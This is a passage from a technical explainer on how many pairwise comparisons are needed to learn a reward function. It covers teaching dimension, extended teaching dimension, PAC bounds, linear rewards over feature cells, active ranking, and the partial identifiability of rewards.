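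If some group of candidates has no good pair, the learner may go through many comparisons that each remove few candidates. The standard way to show this is to suppose that the answers come from an adversary who has not yet chosen a true reward and always gives the answer that removes the fewest candidates. In the five-reward example with single pairs, the adversary answers *a* every time, which removes only one candidate per comparison.

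Bshouty and Makhoul turn this argument into a measure called the *density* of a class:

$$\mathrm{DEN}(C) = \max_{B \subseteq C} \frac{|B| - 1}{\max_x \min(|B_{x,a}|,\ |B_{x,b}|)}.$$

Here B is any group of at least two candidates, and the denominator is the size of the smaller part when the best available pair splits B. If the adversary always gives the answer consistent with most of B, each question removes at most as many members of B as the denominator. The learner has to remove |B| − 1 of them, so L(C) is at least the density. Bshouty and Makhoul also prove that the halving strategy needs at most DEN(C) · ln|C| questions. Together, these bounds guarantee that the strategy needs at most ln|C| times the minimum number of questions.

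For the five rewards with single pairs, the best split of the whole class is one against four, so the density is 4/1 = 4. If the menu also includes the bundle of the first two situations and the bundle of the last two, the density falls to 2. The upper bound is then 2 ln 5, or about 3.2, so halving needs at most three questions.

The density is low only if comparisons can split every part of the class evenly. In the earlier example of acceptable rectangles, a machine has two settings of 20 levels each, and 400 of the 44,100 candidates accept exactly one combination each. Within this group, every comparison splits one candidate from the rest, so the density is at least 399. The learner may have to ask about 399 of the 400 combinations before it knows which one is acceptable, even though a teacher needs only six comparisons for any candidate and the leaf-counting bound is 16.

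Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, describe the same difficulty for intervals on a line. If an interval contains only one of n points, a learner needs on the order of n questions to find that point in the worst case.

A small amount of prior information makes most of these comparisons unnecessary. If the person first names one acceptable combination of the two settings, the learner can hold one setting at its level in that combination and search for the lowest and highest acceptable levels of the other by repeatedly testing the middle of the uncertain range. This takes at most eight comparisons per setting, so 16 comparisons plus the initial example are enough.

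The first few answers are a poor guide to how many questions the learner will need in total. Wang and Dughmi construct finite classes in which progress is slow at first and fast later. One such class has ten groups of 1,024 candidates. The learner can ask whether the target belongs to a particular group, and once it knows the group, ten more questions reveal the target's binary number. It needs at most 20 questions for 10,240 candidates. Yet each "no" to a question about a group removes only a tenth of the original candidates, so the learner may need five answers to remove half of them. A planner who extrapolated from these five answers would greatly overestimate the number of questions needed.

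### The extended teaching dimension

The teaching dimension was far too low for the rectangles because it only covers complete sets of answers that some candidate would give. No candidate rejects all 400 combinations, so a teacher never has to teach that case. But a learner can get 399 rejections in a row and has to plan for them.

The *extended teaching dimension*, also called the generalized teaching dimension, includes these cases. Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, used it to study how many questions a learner needs, and Moshkov had studied the same measure in 1982. Let an answer pattern h contain one answer for each pair on the menu, whether or not any candidate gives all of these answers. A *specifying set* for h is a set of pairs on which at most one candidate agrees with h. Then

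$$\mathrm{ETD}(C) = \max_h\ \min\{|S| : S \text{ is a specifying set for } h\}.$$

If h is a candidate's row, a specifying set for h is a teaching set for that candidate. The extended teaching dimension is therefore at least as large as the teaching dimension.

For the five rewards, adding the full bundle of all four situations to the four single pairs lowered the teaching dimension from 4 to 1, but the extended teaching dimension with these pairs is 4. The extended version also covers answer patterns that no candidate gives, such as the one in which a wins every single pair but the b's win the bundle. Under this pattern, each single pair rules out one of R1 to R4 and the bundle rules out only R0, so it takes four pairs to leave at most one candidate.

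In the worst case, the learner needs four questions on this menu, because every pair, including the full bundle, separates only one candidate from the rest. The average stays at 2.8 for the same reason. Adding the full bundle therefore saves a teacher up to three comparisons but saves the learner none. If the menu instead has the four single pairs and the two bundles of two situations, both benefit, and the teacher needs at most two comparisons and the learner at most three.

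The extended teaching dimension gives a lower bound on the learner-chosen count:

$$L(C) \ge \max(\mathrm{ETD}(C),\ \log_2|C|).$$

The proof again follows a path through the decision tree. At each question, the path takes the branch for the answer given by h, the pattern whose smallest specifying set is largest. The path ends with at most one candidate, so its questions form a specifying set for h. The tree's depth must therefore be at least the size of h's smallest specifying set.

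Moshkov also proved an upper bound, which Bshouty and Makhoul restate. Writing E for the extended teaching dimension, and taking E to be at least 2,

$$L(C) \le E + \frac{E}{\log_2 E}\log_2|C| \le \frac{2E}{\log_2 E}\log_2|C|.$$

The bound comes from a strategy that works in rounds. At the start of a round, the learner constructs the majority pattern, which gives each pair the answer that most remaining candidates give. The learner then finds a specifying set of at most E pairs for this pattern and asks about them one at a time. If an answer goes against the majority, at least half of the remaining candidates are ruled out, and the learner starts a new round. If all the answers agree with the majority, only one candidate is left. The number of candidates can halve at most log₂|C| times, so the learner asks at most E log₂|C| questions.

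The learner can improve on this by always asking next, within each round, about the pair on which the most remaining candidates differ from the majority pattern. If the first unexpected answer comes at the kth question, each of the previous k − 1 questions removed at least as many candidates as remain after the kth, so at most 1/k of the candidates from the start of the round remain. A long round therefore removes a large share of the candidates, which is where the division by log₂ E comes from.

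With 1,000 candidates and an extended teaching dimension of 8, the learner needs at least 10 questions, because log₂ 1,000 is just under 10. The strategy in rounds needs at most 34, but it is hard to compute because finding a smallest specifying set is NP-hard. The halving strategy doesn't need specifying sets, and Bshouty and Makhoul's result limits it to (E + 1) ln|C| questions, which is 62 here.

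The upper bound can't be much lower in general, because Moshkov constructed classes that need this many questions up to a constant factor. But it may be loose for a particular class. For example, rankings of ten items have an extended teaching dimension of 9, the same as their teaching dimension, because any pattern that isn't a ranking contains three items that beat one another in a cycle, and those three pairs rule out every ranking. The upper bound is therefore 70 comparisons, although 22 are enough.

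### Pairs drawn at random

A random draw can repeat a pair whose answer the learner already knows, and it may take a long time to reach the last pair needed. In the five-reward example, R0 requires all four single pairs. With uniform draws and replacement, the first draw always gives a new pair. The next new pair then takes 4/3 draws on average, the third takes 2, and the fourth takes 4. The total is

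$$1 + \frac{4}{3} + 2 + 4 = \frac{25}{3},$$

or about 8.3 draws. R1 to R4 each take four draws on average, as R3 did earlier. If all five candidates are equally likely, the overall average is about 4.9.

Planning for the average number of draws is risky here. To identify R0 with at least 95% probability, the planner has to allow for 16 draws.

Drawing without replacement avoids wasting draws on repeated pairs. Identifying R0 then takes exactly four draws, and identifying each of the others takes 2.5 on average, for an overall average of 2.8. This equals the best result for a learner that picks its own pairs, because every order of the single pairs is equally good in this example. The learner's choice matters when some pairs split the candidates much better than others.

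To identify a ranking of ten items, the sample has to include all nine pairs of neighbours out of the 45 possible pairs. The expected number of draws with replacement is 45 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 127. The table compares the counts for the hardest target in each class.

| Class | Teacher | Learner, worst case | Random draws, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rewards, single pairs | 4 | 4 | 8.3 |
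| Same pattern, 1,000 situations | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 7,485 |
| Rankings of ten items | 9 | 22 | about 127 |

### Predicting well without identifying the reward

Random comparisons look much better if the learner only has to predict most answers correctly. Suppose it may be wrong on up to a share ε of the pairs, weighted by how often each pair comes up. The learner sees the answers to m independently drawn pairs, then picks any candidate reward that agrees with all of them. A candidate is bad if it disagrees with the true reward on more than a share ε of the pairs, weighted the same way.

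A bad candidate survives one draw with a probability below 1 − ε, and it survives all m draws with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than |C| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is below |C|e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|C| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

After that many comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining candidate predicts well. Learning theorists call this standard "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

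With 1,000 candidates, 100 random comparisons are enough to keep wrong predictions to at most 10% with a probability of at least 95%. To keep them to at most 1%, 991 comparisons are enough. The number of candidates matters much less than the accuracy. With a million candidates, 169 comparisons are enough for the 10% target.

These numbers can be far below what identification requires, because the learner doesn't have to rule out candidates that are nearly the same as the true one. For example, the five-reward pattern with 999 situations has 1,000 candidates, and any two of them disagree on at most two of the 999 pairs. A learner that has seen no comparisons can therefore pick any candidate and be wrong on at most 0.2% of the pairs, whereas identifying R0 from random pairs takes about 7,477 draws on average.

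The same bound also covers identification if ε is small enough. If any two candidates differ on at least a share p of the draws, setting ε just below p makes every wrong candidate bad. In the example with 999 situations, p is 1/999, and the bound is about 9,900 draws for 95% confidence. For rankings of ten items, the gap between prediction and identification is much narrower. With 95% confidence, the bound for 90% correct predictions is about 181 draws, and about 230 draws are enough to identify the ranking.

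Goldman and colleagues point out that PAC learning is trivial when the number of possible examples is small, since a learner can see enough random examples to cover almost all of the probability. When there are few possible pairs, a high rate of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the right reward. The error rate also doesn't measure how much reward a wrong prediction loses. A learner that picks R0 when R1 is true makes only one wrong prediction, but it loses a reward of 5 in that situation. The PAC guarantee also applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs.

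### Choosing which random pairs to answer

In pool-based active learning, the learner receives many unanswered pairs drawn at random and chooses which ones a person should answer. *Teaching Dimension and the Complexity of Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2007) adapted the extended teaching dimension to this setting, where the learner only has to predict well. It also gave the first nontrivial general upper bound on the number of answers needed when some of them are wrong.

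The adaptation uses a "growth function", XTD(C, m), which is the largest extended teaching dimension that any selection of m pairs can give. The dimension for each selection is computed by keeping only those pairs' columns of the answer table and merging identical rows. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) summarises Hanneke's bound for error-free answers. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed is at most XTD(C, ⌈1/ε⌉) times the VC dimension. If the growth function levels off at a small value, becoming ten times as accurate takes relatively few extra questions, whereas random comparisons would need ten times as many.

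Hanneke and Yang proved that the growth function equals the smaller of m and the *star number*. The star number is the largest s for which the class contains one candidate and s others, each of which differs from the first on exactly one of s chosen pairs, with a different pair for each. The five rewards form this pattern with s = 4, so their star number is 4.

The ordinary teaching dimension has the same growth function, although the two dimensions can differ on a full menu, as they did for the five rewards with the full bundle. The growth function is based on the worst selection of pairs, and the teaching dimension is 4 again when the selection leaves out the bundle.

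A planner who limits the learner to a random pool therefore has to consider which useful pairs the pool might lack. In the class of 16 candidates and 20 pairs, the learner needs four questions if the last four pairs are available, but 15 if the pool contains only the first 16 pairs. Wang and Dughmi show that the difference can be just as large for infinite classes. For rules that divide a plane along a straight line, a learner limited to a pool needs on the order of 1/ε answers in the worst case, while one that can make up its own questions needs only about ln(1/ε).

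## Counting comparisons for rewards that are weighted sums of features

An answer table needs one row per candidate, but many reward functions come from a formula whose numbers can take infinitely many values. A common formula is the *linear reward*, a weighted sum of known features of the outcome:

$$R(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

φ(x) lists the d features of outcome x, and w lists their weights, which the learner doesn't know. Suppose a delivery robot's routes have two features, minutes saved and units of energy saved. Route x saves three more minutes than route y, while y saves two more units of energy. The *feature difference*, φ(x) − φ(y), is (3, −2), and x is better if 3w₁ − 2w₂ is positive. In general, x is better than y exactly when w · (φ(x) − φ(y)) > 0, so the answer to a comparison depends on the two outcomes only through their feature difference.

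### Cells and their bounding planes

We can treat the weights as a point in d-dimensional space. The weights under which a pair ties form a plane through the origin (a line if there are two features), perpendicular to the difference between the pair's features. The answer to the comparison shows which side of the plane the true weights are on. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses the same representation to apply results about separating points with a plane.

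A menu of n pairs gives n planes, which cut weight space into *cells*. All weight vectors in a cell produce the same answer to every pair on the menu, so they have identical rows and count as one candidate. Multiplying a weight vector by a positive number changes no answers, so each cell is a cone from the origin. We leave out weight vectors that lie on a plane, since they produce ties.

The number of cells has a simple formula if the planes are in *general position*, which here means that no feature difference is a combination of fewer than d others:

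$$N(n, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

We can see why by adding the planes one at a time. The first n − 1 planes cut the nth into N(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing cell in two. Therefore N(n, d) = N(n − 1, d) + N(n − 1, d − 1), and the formula satisfies this rule.

The smallest teaching set for a cell consists of the pairs whose planes bound it. These pairs are enough because the cell is exactly the region on the correct side of all its bounding planes. Each pair is also necessary because only it rules out the neighbouring cell across its plane, which matches the target cell's answers on every other pair.

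This makes the teaching set easy to compute, although the general problem is NP-hard. For each pair, the planner reverses the answer to that pair, keeps the other n − 1 answers, and uses linear programming to check whether any weights satisfy them all. If some do, the pair belongs to the teaching set. The planner solves n small linear programs and does not need to list the cells.

### Two features and 100 pairs

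With two features, 100 pairs give 100 lines through the origin, which cut the plane into 200 wedges. Two lines bound each wedge, so a teacher needs two comparisons for any target.

A learner that picks its own pairs needs at most eight comparisons. The first answer leaves half of the plane, which contains 100 wedges separated by 99 lines. The learner then asks about the middle remaining line each time, and seven more answers are enough because 2⁷ = 128. No method can guarantee fewer than eight, because seven answers can distinguish at most 128 wedges and the whole plane has 200.

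The learner needs both bounding lines. If the pairs come in random order without repeats, the later of the two appears on average at position 2 × 101/3, or about 67.

Knowing the signs of the weights reduces the number of cells. Ge and colleagues assume that no weight is negative, which is reasonable if more of every feature is better. If the 100 lines are evenly spaced, only about 50 of them cross the quarter of the plane where both weights are positive. In each of the other pairs, one outcome is better on both features, so the learner already knows the answer. A learner then needs about six comparisons, while a teacher still needs two for most targets.

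The next table keeps 100 pairs in general position and varies the number of features. The teacher's column gives the average over all cells. The learner's column gives the lower bound from counting leaves, and the last column gives the average for pairs in random order without repeats.

| Features | Cells | Teacher | Learner, at least | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 8 | 67 |
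| 3 | 9,902 | 4.0 | 14 | 76 to 81 |
| 5 | 7,852,352 | 8.0 | 23 | 84 to 90 |
| 10 | about 3.8 trillion | 18.0 | 42 | 92 to 96 |

### Why the teacher's average stays near twice the number of features

The teacher's column comes from a method that *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (Kumar, Singla and colleagues, 2020) uses to study this problem. The method is to count the cells and the *faces*, the pieces into which the planes cut one another. Each face separates two cells, so the average number of bounding planes per cell is twice the number of faces divided by the number of cells.

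Their main result is for planes that need not pass through the origin. In general position, n such planes in d dimensions make

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i} \text{ cells} \quad\text{and}\quad n\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i} \text{ faces}.$$

Five lines in a plane, for example, make 16 cells and 25 faces. Each face borders two cells, so a cell has 50/16, or about 3.1, faces on average. For large n, n planes in d dimensions make about n^d/d! cells and n^d/(d − 1)! faces, so the average number of faces per cell approaches 2d as n grows.

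For planes through the origin, Kumar and colleagues fix the answer to one pair and divide all the weights by one of them. Only the ratios of the weights affect the answers, so this loses no information. The d weights become d − 1 ratios, and the planes no longer pass through a common point, so the average for a linear reward with d features is close to 2(d − 1), as in the table.

The learner in their analysis goes through the pairs in random order and asks only about those whose planes cut the region that is still possible, because it can work out the other answers itself. After k pairs, this region is usually small, and the probability that the next plane cuts it is at most a constant times d/k. Adding these probabilities over n pairs gives an average of order d log n questions. If the learner instead asks about pairs drawn at random, without skipping any, the average is of order n.

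With ten features, the teacher still needs an average of 18 comparisons when the number of available pairs grows from 100 to 1,000. The learner's lower bound rises from 42 to 73, and the average for random order rises to between 910 and 948.

These averages depend on how the target is drawn. Kumar and colleagues give every cell the same probability, regardless of its width. Drawing the direction of the weights at random instead favors wide cells, which tend to have more sides. With three features and many planes in random directions, the teacher's average rises from 4 to π²/2, or about 4.9, by a classical result on random lines. If a planner expects simple weights, such as all weight on one feature, the cells may be unusual, and it is better to compute their teaching sets directly.

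### A cell with as many sides as there are pairs

In the worst case, it takes on the order of n comparisons whether the teacher chooses them, the learner chooses them or they are drawn at random. Kumar and colleagues show this by placing n points on an arc of a circle and drawing the tangent line at each point. The cell that contains the arc touches every tangent, so it has n sides. They extend the construction to higher dimensions with a sphere.

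For a linear reward, a teacher can need to show every pair even with only three features. Take n directions around a circle, and let the pair for the angle θ have the feature difference (cos θ, sin θ, 1). If the true weights are (0, 0, 1), the third feature decides every pair. The cell around these weights is a pyramid with n sides, one for each pair, so a teacher has to show all n pairs.

The five-reward example has this form if a1 to a4 have the features (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), and every b has the features (0, 0, 0). The following weights reproduce all the answers in the original table, though not the sizes of the rewards.

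| Candidate | Weights | Comparisons if only these five are possible | Comparisons if any weights are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| R1 | (−2, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| R2 | (0, −2, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| R3 | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| R4 | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | 3 |

If any weights are possible, the four planes make 14 cells, so all but two of the 16 conceivable rows occur. Showing that b1 beats a1 is no longer enough to identify R1, because some rivals choose b1 and also choose b in one other situation. The teacher also has to show that a2 and a4 win. It can leave out the third pair, because the features of a1 and a3 have the same sum as those of a2 and a4, so the other three answers imply that a3 wins. Averaged over all 14 cells, the teacher needs 48/14, or about 3.4, comparisons, compared with 1.6 for the list of five. A learner that picks its own pairs needs four comparisons in the worst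 case either way.

Wang and Dughmi describe the same difficulty in terms of the pairs. If the feature differences lie on a convex curve, a straight cut can separate any one of them from the rest, so the learner may have to check them one by one. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, point out that this can happen even if the learner already knows the direction of the cut to within a tiny angle. A good initial guess at the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a few comparisons will be enough, since the planes may all pass through the range of weights that is still uncertain.

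### When someone can make up the pairs

The n-sided pyramid is hard to teach only because the menu lacks useful pairs. Suppose there are 100 directions around the circle, and each rival of the true weights (0, 0, 1) reverses just one answer by a small margin. A new pair with the feature difference (1, 0, 0.01) would rule out about half of the rivals, because they favour the second outcome while the true weights slightly favour the first. Ruling out that many rivals with the original menu would take about 50 comparisons. A learner can use more pairs like this to keep halving the remaining rivals.

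Black and colleagues report that the best known algorithm of this kind needs on the order of d log² d · log n questions for n points in d dimensions, even in the worst case. But they warn that made-up questions are often unrealistic and may have no sensible answer.

They therefore look for cases in which a learner limited to existing items can still do well. In terms of rewards, suppose a person says whether each of n outcomes is better than a reference outcome whose worth is unknown. The learner knows that the true weights point in one of D directions. Each direction puts the outcomes in a known order, with all the outcomes that beat the reference at one end. The obvious method is to run a separate binary search along each order, then ask up to D further questions to find the right one. With 20 directions and 1,000 outcomes, this takes about 220 questions. The algorithm of Black and colleagues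 instead picks questions that serve several searches at once. Every few questions, it either eliminates a direction or shrinks the set of undecided outcomes by a constant factor. It needs on the order of D + log n questions, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

For example, a single unknown feature may decide whether an outcome is acceptable. Then there is one direction per feature, or two if less of a feature may be better, so the count is of order d + log n.

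### Recovering the weights as well as the answers

Identifying a cell determines the answer to every comparison on the menu, but many weights remain possible within the cell. With 100 evenly spaced lines, each cell is a wedge 1.8 degrees wide. If all the lines lie close to one axis, some wedges are nearly 180 degrees wide, and a learner who knows every answer may still know very little about the weights.

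Ge and colleagues prove that, when pairs are drawn at random, predicting answers can take far fewer comparisons than estimating the weights. If the answers contain no errors, a learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε random comparisons to correctly predict all but a fraction ε of new answers, with probability at least 1 − δ. For many distributions of pairs, however, no reasonable number of random comparisons is enough to estimate the weights. A learner that can choose any pair to compare can estimate them efficiently.

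One way to find the weights is to measure the trade-offs between features. Suppose there are ten features with positive weights, and outcomes can have any combination of feature values. The learner first finds the feature with the largest weight, using nine comparisons between unit gains in different features. For each of the other nine features, it then finds how much of the top feature is worth as much as one unit of that feature. This amount lies between 0 and 1, and ten comparisons, each halving the remaining range, determine it to within a thousandth. The total is 99 comparisons.

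A teacher that can make up its own pairs needs only d comparisons, one per feature, to teach the weights to any accuracy, because d planes can surround the true weights as tightly as the teacher likes. Two points were likewise enough to teach a threshold to any accuracy. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly gives p + 1 comparisons for p features, when the answers include the degree of preference. It adds that real datasets should need significantly more, since developers generally don't know whether the reward is linear or which comparisons to choose.

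### When the pairs share items

General position is a strong assumption about a menu. It can hold if every outcome appears in only one pair, as in the five-reward example or in a dataset with two responses to each prompt. It fails if the menu contains all the pairs among a set of items, because the feature difference between items 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. The three planes for these pairs therefore share more points than planes in general position would.

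In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) study a menu of this kind. Each of m items has a known position in a d-dimensional space, and the person has an unknown ideal point in that space. The person prefers whichever of two items is closer to the ideal point. The boundary for a pair is the plane halfway between the two items, and each cell contains the ideal points that produce one ranking.

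This reward is also linear. The squared distance from item θ to the ideal point r is |θ|² − 2r·θ + |r|², and the last term is the same for every item. The reward is therefore a weighted sum of the item's d coordinates and its squared length, with a known negative weight on the squared length.

The number of possible rankings, Q(m, d), follows the rule

$$Q(m, d) = Q(m-1, d) + (m-1)\,Q(m-1, d-1),$$

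with Q(1, d) = Q(m, 0) = 1. For a fixed d, it grows roughly like m^(2d), much more slowly than the m! rankings that are possible without positions. Ten items in a plane have 916 possible rankings instead of 3,628,800. For 100 items in a plane, there are about 12 million, so counting leaves gives a lower bound of 24 comparisons. For arbitrary rankings of 100 items, the bound is 525.

Jamieson and Nowak's learner adds the items in random order and uses binary search to find each new item's place. It requests a comparison only if the answer doesn't already follow from earlier ones. When k items are in place, the probability that a comparison with the next item must be requested is of order d/k², so most comparisons soon become unnecessary. If all possible rankings are equally likely, the average number of requested comparisons is of order d log m. If no ranking is more than c times as likely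 as under equal probabilities, the average rises by at most a factor of c. In simulations with 100 items in 1 to 100 dimensions, the learner never requested more than twice as many comparisons as the lower bound.

A learner that sees random pairs needs far more comparisons. At least d planes bound every cell, and the learner must see the pairs that correspond to all of them. For 100 items with two features each, it must see at least about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs to have a 50% chance of identifying the ranking.

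The shared items also limit the worst case. Every cell corresponds to a ranking, and the m − 1 comparisons between neighbours always determine a ranking, so no cell can have more than m − 1 sides. Jamieson and Nowak show that one cell has this many if the items lie along part of a parabola, and a learner may then need at least m − 1 questions. This limit grows linearly with the number of items, while the number of pairs grows quadratically. With 100 items, the general worst case is 4,950 comparisons from a teacher, but 99 are always enough.

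The table below compares 45 pairs in general position with the 45 pairs among ten items whose feature values have no other special relations. Both columns assume three features.

| | General position | All pairs among ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1,982 | 1,742 |
| Teacher, average | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Teacher, largest possible count | 45 | 9 |
| Learner, largest possible count | 45 | at most 22 |

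The figure of 22 is the most comparisons that merge insertion needs to rank ten items. Assuming general position therefore approximates the average number of comparisons well here, but not the worst case.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that a teacher needs on the order of d comparisons on average in Jamieson and Nowak's setting. The constants in this proof are unreliable for planning because it counts each face once, although each face bounds two cells. When d is large enough to allow every ranking, the proof's formula gives an average of (m − 1)/2 comparisons, but every ranking needs m − 1.

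Features with only a few possible values depart from general position in another way. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, but many pairs have the same or exactly opposite feature differences and so share a plane. The planner can merge these pairs, which leaves only 29,524 different planes. Features that always vary together also reduce the count. Kumar and colleagues show that d can be replaced by the number of independent directions among the planes, though the missing directions may still matter elsewhere. For the teacher's average, they cite a 1991 result by Fukuda and colleagues that gives an upper bound of order d for any arrangement of planes, whether or not it is in general position.

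Real answers may not fit the features. Jamieson and Nowak used human judgments of how similar 100 sonar signals were to place the signals in two or three dimensions. These positions contradicted 23% of the comparisons in two dimensions and 21% in three. Strict elimination would soon have emptied the version space, so they used a majority-vote version of their algorithm. It used 14.5% of the comparisons in two dimensions and 18.5% in three, and its rankings disagreed with 31% and 29% of the people's judgments, respectively. Most of this error came from the positions, not the small number of questions.

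### When the features are unknown too

All these counts assume that the learner knows which features matter. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, drops this assumption. Each item is a list of p numbers, called an activation, and the relevant features are unknown combinations of these numbers. A triplet comparison shows whether item y or item z is closer to item x. The distance depends on an unknown symmetric matrix Φ:

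$$\text{distance}(x, y) = (x - y)^\top \Phi\, (x - y).$$

If x is the ideal outcome and closer outcomes are better, the reward is again linear. Its features are the products of the entries of x − y, and its weights come from the entries of Φ. There are p(p + 1)/2 different products, so describing each item with ten numbers gives 55 weights. Not knowing the features makes the number of unknowns grow with the square of p.

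In Kumar's setting, an agent that knows Φ chooses the comparisons and can stretch an item until the two distances are exactly equal. A tie is much more informative than an ordinary answer, because it places Φ on a plane instead of on one side of it. Multiplying Φ by a positive number changes no answer, so Φ only has to be determined up to scale. For this, p(p + 1)/2 − 1 ties are enough, or 54 when p = 10, and some matrices need this many. If the learner knew that the ten numbers were themselves the features, with only their weights missing, nine ties would be enough.

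The count is smaller if only a few combinations matter. If Φ has rank r, meaning that the distance depends on r independent combinations of the p numbers, the number of ties is of order

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} + (p - r) - 1.$$

With p = 10 and r = 4, the expression equals 15. The agent teaches the r relevant combinations in detail and needs only one tie for each of the other p − r directions to show that moving along it has no effect.

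This saving requires being able to construct any activation. If each activation may have only two nonzero entries, Kumar's upper bound is p(p + 1)/2, whatever the rank. The count is also of order p²/2 if activations are drawn from a continuous random distribution. Two random activations almost never produce a tie, so Kumar still lets the agent rescale them. Only their directions are therefore random, and the result doesn't apply to random pairs with ordinary answers.

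If a person says only which item is closer, a learner that picks its own comparisons would need about 540 answers to determine 54 ratios, each to within a thousandth of its possible range, even if every answer halved the remaining possibilities.

Kumar tested the bounds on ChessGPT, a language model trained on chess games. Other researchers had described the activity in one of its layers with a dictionary of 4,096 features, each a list of 512 numbers. The corresponding matrix has p = 4,096 and rank 512. Kumar measured success by the correlation between the entries of the learned and true matrices, because calculations of this size can run into numerical problems.

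| How the agent obtained the activations | Comparisons | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed from the matrix's structure | 134,912 | 0.94 |
| Constructed with at most two nonzero entries | 8,390,656 | 0.98 |
| Sampled with few nonzero entries | 10 million | 0.97 |
| Sampled with few nonzero entries | 4 million | 0.96 |
| Sampled with few nonzero entries | 2 million | 0.83 |
| Sampled with few nonzero entries | 1 million | 0.72 |

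## Recognising when no number of comparisons is enough

The counts so far apply only if the true reward is among the candidates and the menu can separate it from the others. If either condition fails, asking more questions from the same menu doesn't help. The planner can often tell that the menu is inadequate before asking any questions, but can usually detect a missing candidate only from the answers.

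### Changes that leave every answer the same

Multiplying every reward, or every weight of a linear reward, by the same positive number doesn't change the answer to any comparison. Error-free comparisons therefore can't determine the scale of the rewards, although answers with errors sometimes can.

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the total of an n-step trajectory by cn. If the two trajectories in a pair have the same number of steps, their totals rise equally and the answer to the comparison stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that, for language model reward models, pairwise data can identify only differences in reward.

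*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 10 in one street and 0 everywhere else. A robot gains 10 when it enters the street and loses 10 when it leaves, so driving through doesn't change its total reward. In general, the added terms for the intermediate states cancel, and a trajectory of n steps gains γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Two trajectories with the same length, first state and last state gain the same amount, so the added terms don't change the result of comparing them.

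### What trajectory comparisons determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains unknown about a reward function after unlimited comparisons. They assume finitely many states and actions, discounted future rewards, and complete trajectories that never end. A step (a state, an action and the next state) is *impossible* if the action can't lead from the first state to the second, and *unreachable* if no possible trajectory from a starting state contains it.

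| What the person compares, without error | Changes that never alter an answer | Are there others? |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of trajectories, of any length | Positive rescaling; any change to impossible steps | In some environments |
| Whole trajectories from starting states | Positive rescaling; potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states; any change to unreachable steps | The theorem leaves this open |
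| Lotteries over whole trajectories | The same as for whole trajectories | No |

Comparing pieces of any length rules out most potential shaping, because the pieces don't have to share endpoints. The person can even compare a single step with doing nothing, which shows whether the step's reward is positive. But in some environments, every change that keeps the steps' rewards in the same order and keeps zero at zero is consistent with all these comparisons. In every environment, the comparisons rule out all other changes, except changes to the rewards of impossible steps.

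A lottery is a gamble, such as an even chance of one trajectory or another. Comparing lotteries shows the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, which error-free comparisons of single trajectories may not.

### When the same answers fit opposite best choices

Positive rescaling and potential shaping never change which behaviour is best. Other changes to the reward can change it, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows with a choice between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action earns 0, while the risky action wins half the time and loses 10 otherwise. If a win is worth 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average, and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, it earns −0.5 on average, and the agent should play safe. Under both rewards, winning beats the safe outcome and the safe outcome beats losing, so comparisons of outcomes can't show which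 action is right.

The five-reward example has the same problem if the agent must commit to a or b before it learns which of four equally likely situations it is in. Under R1, b earns 5/4 on average and a earns 3/4, so b is better. If b1 were worth 2 instead of 5, b would earn 2/4, and a would be better. The four-pair menu can't distinguish these two versions of R1, but comparing an equal-chance lottery over the four a's with one over the four b's can.

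Short clips can mislead even when nothing is random. Suppose a robot can leave a building directly, with a penalty of 3, or by a two-step detour, with a penalty of 1 per step. The detour is better, but if the penalty were 2 per step, the direct exit would be better. In one-step clips, a detour step beats the direct exit in both cases, whereas comparing the two complete routes shows which is better.

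Adding a constant to the reward also matters when the agent can influence how long the task lasts. In a grid where each step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal, the best behaviour is to go there quickly. Adding 2 makes each step earn +1, so the best behaviour is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between clips of equal length get the same answers under both rewards, but a single comparison between a five-step route and a ten-step route to the goal would distinguish them. In the experiments of *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, agents in such tasks did extremely badly unless the researchers corrected for this ambiguity. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding pairs that reduce the ambiguity led to near-optimal behaviour more often in all its datasets.

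### When only the best behaviour has to be right

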